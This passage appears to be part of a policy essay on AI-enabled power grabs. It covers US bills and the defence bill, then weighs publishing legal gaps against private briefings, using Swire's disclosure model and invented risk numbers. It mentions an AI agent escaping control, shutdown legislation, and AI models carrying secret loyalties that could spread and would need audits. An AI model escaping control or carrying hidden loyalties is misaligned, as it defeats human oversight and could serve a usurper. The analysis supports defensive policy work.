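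The traditional answer would have been to move the switch to an independent agency. That answer is weaker now because, as Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. She still favours an expert agency, bound by specific duties and deadlines, with rules that citizens and state attorneys general can enforce. Enforcement by citizens and states may matter most here, since a president cannot fire a state attorney general.

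An expert report commissioned by California's governor proposes letting the state, too, order a dangerous model to shut down. That would give the power to someone outside the president's control, but it would also let either the president or the state alone shut down a model that much of the country relied on. The argument about shared control calls for a rule that both must agree. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, think Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That is a good reason for national rules, but executives have usually gained emergency powers on the same grounds.

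### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so a bill to restrain the president would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans already want a bill to restrain AI companies, so that bill might not need an override.

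Even so, bipartisan interest has not yet led to votes. In September the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown. Another bill, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying AI agents and revoking their access.

Some pending proposals would make a power grab harder by accident. Kornbluh reports that a bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check a model before its release or broad internal use. That would make it harder for a chief executive to give himself a far better model than anyone else had, though he might argue that using it alone was not "broad" use. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. A ban would slow a process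 that might put one company far ahead, and it would interrupt the chain of models through which a secret loyalty could spread.

None of this would settle whether a military drone must follow the law when it conflicts with the president's orders. The obvious place to settle that is still the annual defence bill, which the president usually wants for other reasons. Congress used one in 2008 to take back the expanded power over troops. The next bill will be the first that a Democratic Congress has written for this president since AI became a major military technology. Democrats will have a strong incentive to present limits on his command as limits on him personally, because that would please their voters, but it would also lose them the Republican votes they need.

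### Has attention reached this threat?

The public and lawmakers have paid attention to AI and to some parts of this problem. Millions of people heard in 2026 that the government wanted AI without a private company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Senators wrote bills about both issues. Rozenshtein and Forethought have also published their arguments.

It is much harder to find signs that voters or most legislators have connected AI with power grabs. The polls measured unease and concern about chaos and targeting. Three state legislatures adopted a definition of catastrophe that includes AI acting outside anyone's control but mostly excludes AI controlled by one person. The Senate draft protects a commander's control over weapons but has little about how the country would control the commander. ControlAI's briefings on AI have probably reached more lawmakers than any lecture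 has, but they are about extinction.

One reason may be that there have been incidents involving the other dangers. An AI agent escaped in July, and a kill switch bill followed soon after. The closest to an incident involving power was the Anthropic dispute, which people could easily mistake for a disagreement over a contract. Hadshar gives further reasons to expect this to continue. She thinks war, unemployment and perhaps the rights of AI systems will compete for people's attention, and that people will struggle to tell ordinary corruption from the kind that permanently takes away their power. She also worries that the very rich might buy off those who could object.

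Pessimism about legislators may be overstated, because they can improve a list of rules in a defence bill without believing that a coup could happen. A senator could propose adding that automated weapons must comply with the Constitution and federal law, and that no single person may order a large deployment of them inside the United States. These additions would take about two lines, but the senator would still have to explain to colleagues why they were needed.

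## Comparing the risks of openness and secrecy

A senator who explains in public why military drones must be able to follow the Constitution also tells a would-be usurper that no rule yet requires this. Whether the explanation is worth that risk depends on how much it helps each side and how long the legal gap takes to fix. A model from computer security helps answer the first question, and simple arithmetic helps answer the second.

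### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, noticed that experts gave opposite advice about secrecy. Programmers said there was "no security through obscurity", while the armed forces had taught that "loose lips sink ships". His 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises, sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

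| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that are already easy to find | Open source: program code that outsiders can test and correct |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a base's hidden traps | Information sharing: a warning that the CIA passes to the FBI |

How well secrecy works depends largely on whether the attacker is trying for the first time. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft from 2001, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser new to the path may fall in, but if he survives, he will walk around the pit next time and can tell his friends where it is. Hiding the pit therefore works best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one, and they cannot share what they learn. Software usually meets none of these conditions,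 because hackers can try thousands of attacks, see which ones work and post the results online. A defender can regain some surprise by moving the pits between attacks, much as people change their passwords.

Swire (2004) told a computer security mailing list that his article could be read as asking how widely Kerckhoffs's assumption applies. Some readers doubted that his factors were easy to use. The security expert Adam Shostack liked the article but warned in *Swire on Disclosure* that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that making this estimate was often hard.

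Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on the same mailing list that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack" (Aitel 2004). A hacker mostly studies a program on his own computer, where he controls everything and can restart the program as often as he likes, which is different from breaking into somebody else's live system.

### Applying the model to power grabs

Power grabs are rare in established democracies, and a plotter who fails may go to prison, so he cannot keep trying as a hacker can. If he succeeds, the defenders may have no later chance to use what they have learned. Both points favour secrecy. But power grabs may not stay rare. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them, which suggests that they are rare in some countries because of obstacles that AI might remove.

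Aitel's distinction weakens the argument from rarity. A plotter may get only one real attempt, but he can study the law as often as he likes. He can ask an AI model to argue both sides of a loophole until he knows every objection. But he can't easily rehearse how people will react. Yoon could read the constitution, but he could not have known that an officer would delay the helicopters. In a similar example from Swire, someone attacking a power grid may be unable to find out in advance how several control centres depend on one another. Secrecy about such reactions and dependencies still protects the defenders, at least until machines make the reactions easier to simulate.

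Plotters also learn from other people's attempts. Chesebro found his precedent in Hawaii's 1960 electoral votes. Anyone planning martial law today can study hours of video from Seoul and would probably shut down the telephone networks, a lesson no government could have kept secret.

Public rules and the likelihood that attackers are insiders also strengthen the case for openness. Swire thought it prudent to assume that a determined and competent enemy already knows about any flaw the defenders know about. Secrecy works better against amateurs, who often don't know even what has been published. Insiders can still overlook a flaw, as Australia's politicians did.

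The model is most useful for thinking about defenders. Swire concluded that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders can identify their own side and order it to adopt a better defence. Disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to make the repair. A legislature closely fits that description, because some members may support the usurper and nobody can command the rest to pass a bill. A Defense Department directive is much nearer to the military case, so the model supports public argument for statutes and private briefing for directives.

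### When the government is the defender

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, formally analysed the related question of when a government should publish information that could help both terrorists and the people trying to stop them. They found that publishing details of a known weak point can reduce the expected damage even if it makes an attack more likely, because it may also make the attack less likely to succeed. The case for publishing is strongest when it would greatly improve the defence, the terrorists probably know about the weakness already, and officials would face little extra blame if an attack followed.

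Some of Shapiro and Siegel's examples show people failing to act on private warnings. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu found ways terrorists could poison the American milk supply, and told government and industry months before publishing their analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services still tried to stop publication. Shapiro and Siegel point out that this made sense only if the department knew the dairies had not fixed the problem. Similarly, power companies became serious about stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many articles had described the danger.

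People who reveal weaknesses have a motive to believe such stories. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article that recommends self-restraint, notes that they often say they force repairs that would not otherwise happen, while critics accuse them of recklessly endangering the public. The same disclosure can force a repair and recklessly endanger the public.

Shapiro and Siegel also assume that the government wants to protect society. That assumption is reasonable for terrorism, but in a power grab the official who decides what to release may be the attacker. Their analysis therefore probably understates the case for openness when the executive holds the secret. It is less informative about a well-meaning private researcher who has found a gap in a statute.

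### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose such a researcher is choosing between a private briefing and publication. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the arguments fit together.

Let *r* be the yearly chance that someone successfully uses the flaw while few people know about it, and let *T* be the repair time in years. Publicity multiplies the number of attempts by *m*. Public vigilance multiplies each attempt's chance of success by *d*, so *d* = 1 means that vigilance has no effect and *d* = 0.5 means that it halves the chance. The total risk before the repair is then roughly:

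- Private briefing: *r* × *T*
- Openness: *r* × *m* × *d* × *T*

Assume that *r* is 0.5%, and that a private briefing leads to a repair in 20 years while openness leads to a repair in five years.

| Assumptions | Risk under private briefing | Risk under openness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in 20 years or 5, *m* = 2, *d* = 1 | 0.5% × 20 = 10% | 0.5% × 2 × 1 × 5 = 5% |
| The same, but *m* = 4 | 10% | 0.5% × 4 × 1 × 5 = 10% |
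| Only 3 years, no repair in time, *m* = 2, *d* = 1 | 0.5% × 3 = 1.5% | 0.5% × 2 × 1 × 3 = 3% |
| The same, but *d* = 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% × 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5% |

(Multiplying like this slightly overstates the risk. A 0.5% chance repeated for 20 years comes to about 9.5%.)

In the first row, publicity doubles the attempts and vigilance has no effect, but openness still halves the total risk because the flaw exists for a quarter as long. The two policies would be equally dangerous if publicity quadrupled the attempts.

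More generally, openness is safer whenever *m* × *d* is smaller than the private repair time divided by the public one, which here is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The yearly risk *r* doesn't affect this comparison, so two people who disagree widely about how likely a power grab is could still agree about whether to publish, as long as they agreed about the other inputs.

The example sets *r* at 0.5% for a single flaw, which is fairly high. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives an estimate of 10% over 30 years for AI-enabled coups, or about 0.35% a year for all such coups together if the risk is constant. Dividing *r* by ten would cut the risk under both policies to a tenth and leave the comparison between them unchanged.

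### If only three years remain

In the lower half of the table, AI capable of supporting a power grab is assumed to arrive in three years, before either policy can repair the law. The flaw then stays open for three years under both policies, so the faster repair no longer helps. Openness is safer only if *m* × *d* is below 1. For example, if publicity doubles the attempts, vigilance has to cut their chance of success by more than half.

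The change comes well before three years. With these numbers, and if vigilance brings no benefit, openness carries a total risk of 5%, which private briefing would take ten years to reach. Someone who expects the flaw to matter for only eight years should therefore keep it secret, even though a public campaign would repair it in five.

Short timelines thus weaken the most distinctive argument for openness, that laws cannot be repaired in secret. The argument may still be correct, but the repair would come too late. The case for openness then has to rest on vigilance, which means officers who recognise an unlawful order, lawyers who have their answers ready, and citizens who know where to gather. Vigilance might be quite effective over three years, since armies would probably still depend on people who can refuse. As machines later replace those people, *d* would move back towards 1.

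One limitation of the three-year calculation is that it ends just as the danger arrives. That makes sense if what happens then will settle who holds power. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, gives the example of a troopship whose route the navy must hide. That secret needs to last only until the ship arrives, whereas a gap in a constitution may stay dangerous for much longer.

Suppose instead that the new technology only doubles the yearly risk, from 0.5% to 1%, and that nobody seizes power at once. Openness would carry a 3% risk over the first three years and 2% in each of the next two, for a total of 7%. Private briefing would carry a 1.5% risk over the first three years and 1% in each of the next 17, for a total of 18.5%. Short timelines therefore favour secrecy only if one expects to have no time to repair the law after the technology arrives.

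Some repairs can be made within three years, since a directive or a model spec needs no legislation. If private briefing produced such a repair within a year, the risk would be only 0.5%, and publishing first would be hard to justify. A researcher with little time might therefore do better to look for safeguards that a few people can adopt.

### Which numbers does history supply?

The past cases are most informative about repair times. After publication, repairs took two years for the phone records, more than three for the Electoral Count Act and almost seven for South Korea's martial law. Five years is therefore a plausible repair time for a flaw that experts have published, and a much shorter time is plausible after a crisis. No case supports the 20-year figure for private briefing. The only long test ended early because of the leak, and nobody knows how much longer the briefed committees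 would have waited.

The best measurements of *m* come from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws whose details reached fewer people. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. This supports the assumption that *m* is above 1, but software attacks take far fewer resources than coups. The political evidence is thinner. Eastman used Foley's article, while there is no sign that South Korea's plotters needed the newspapers.

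AI may be lowering *m*. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that AI agents can now find the same software flaw independently and cheaply, so defenders no longer gain a head start from a period of silence. If so, *r* would rise because more attackers would find the flaw on their own, and *m* would fall because they would learn less from publication. Both policies would become more dangerous, but openness would look better by comparison. Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway is one of the factors Shevlane and Dafoe identified.

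Vigilance is the hardest input to estimate, and the three-year case depends on it. The examples of Pence's lawyers and the crowd in Seoul suggest that *d* can be below 1, but neither example shows what publicising one particular gap would add.

### What the calculation leaves out

The original example assumes that every public campaign eventually succeeds. Suppose instead that some fail, and that each failure leaves a well-known flaw open for 20 years, with twice as many attempts to exploit it. Each failed campaign would then carry about a 20% risk of a power grab, compared with 5% for a successful one. If more than a third of campaigns failed, openness would be riskier than private briefing is in the original example. The stalled reform of the Insurrection Act shows that failure is a serious possibility.

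Polarisation could also change the result. If each party treated the warning as an attack on its own leader and the public repair took ten years, openness would lose its advantage. A frightened and divided country might also have a higher *r* whatever the researcher did.

Vigilance can fade while the published information stays available. Shapiro and Siegel describe how Washington DC banned trains carrying deadly chemicals from tracks near the capital after a crash elsewhere released toxic gas, but the courts overturned the ban. They note that such measures sometimes last only until private interests reassert themselves. They also found that defending one target can send attackers to another. Likewise, a president who loses one emergency power may look for a substitute, which the calculation does not account for because it treats each flaw separately.

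The most important omission may be that a researcher can change policy over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long it is best to wait before publishing a software flaw, while its maker is supposed to prepare a fix. A researcher could similarly spend two years helping a few legislators draft a bill, then publish the flaw together with the remedy. If the public stage then took three years, the total risk would be 2 × 0.5% + 3 × 1% = 4%, a little lower than with immediate publication. If it still took five years, the total would be 6%. With these numbers, private preparation is better than immediate publication only if each year of it shortens the public stage by more than six months.

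She could also publish some of the information and keep the rest secret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants supported sharing the general lessons of AI risk models widely while keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This approach suits audits for secret loyalties. Swire noted that an intruder discovers a pit by falling in but learns nothing from being recorded by a hidden camera, so defenders gain by keeping surveillance secret even where openness is otherwise better. Congress could publish the rule that military AI must have no secret loyalties, and say who checks, while the auditors kept their test scenarios secret and changed them unpredictably each year. A chief executive would then know what the law forbade but not which scenarios his model would be tested on.
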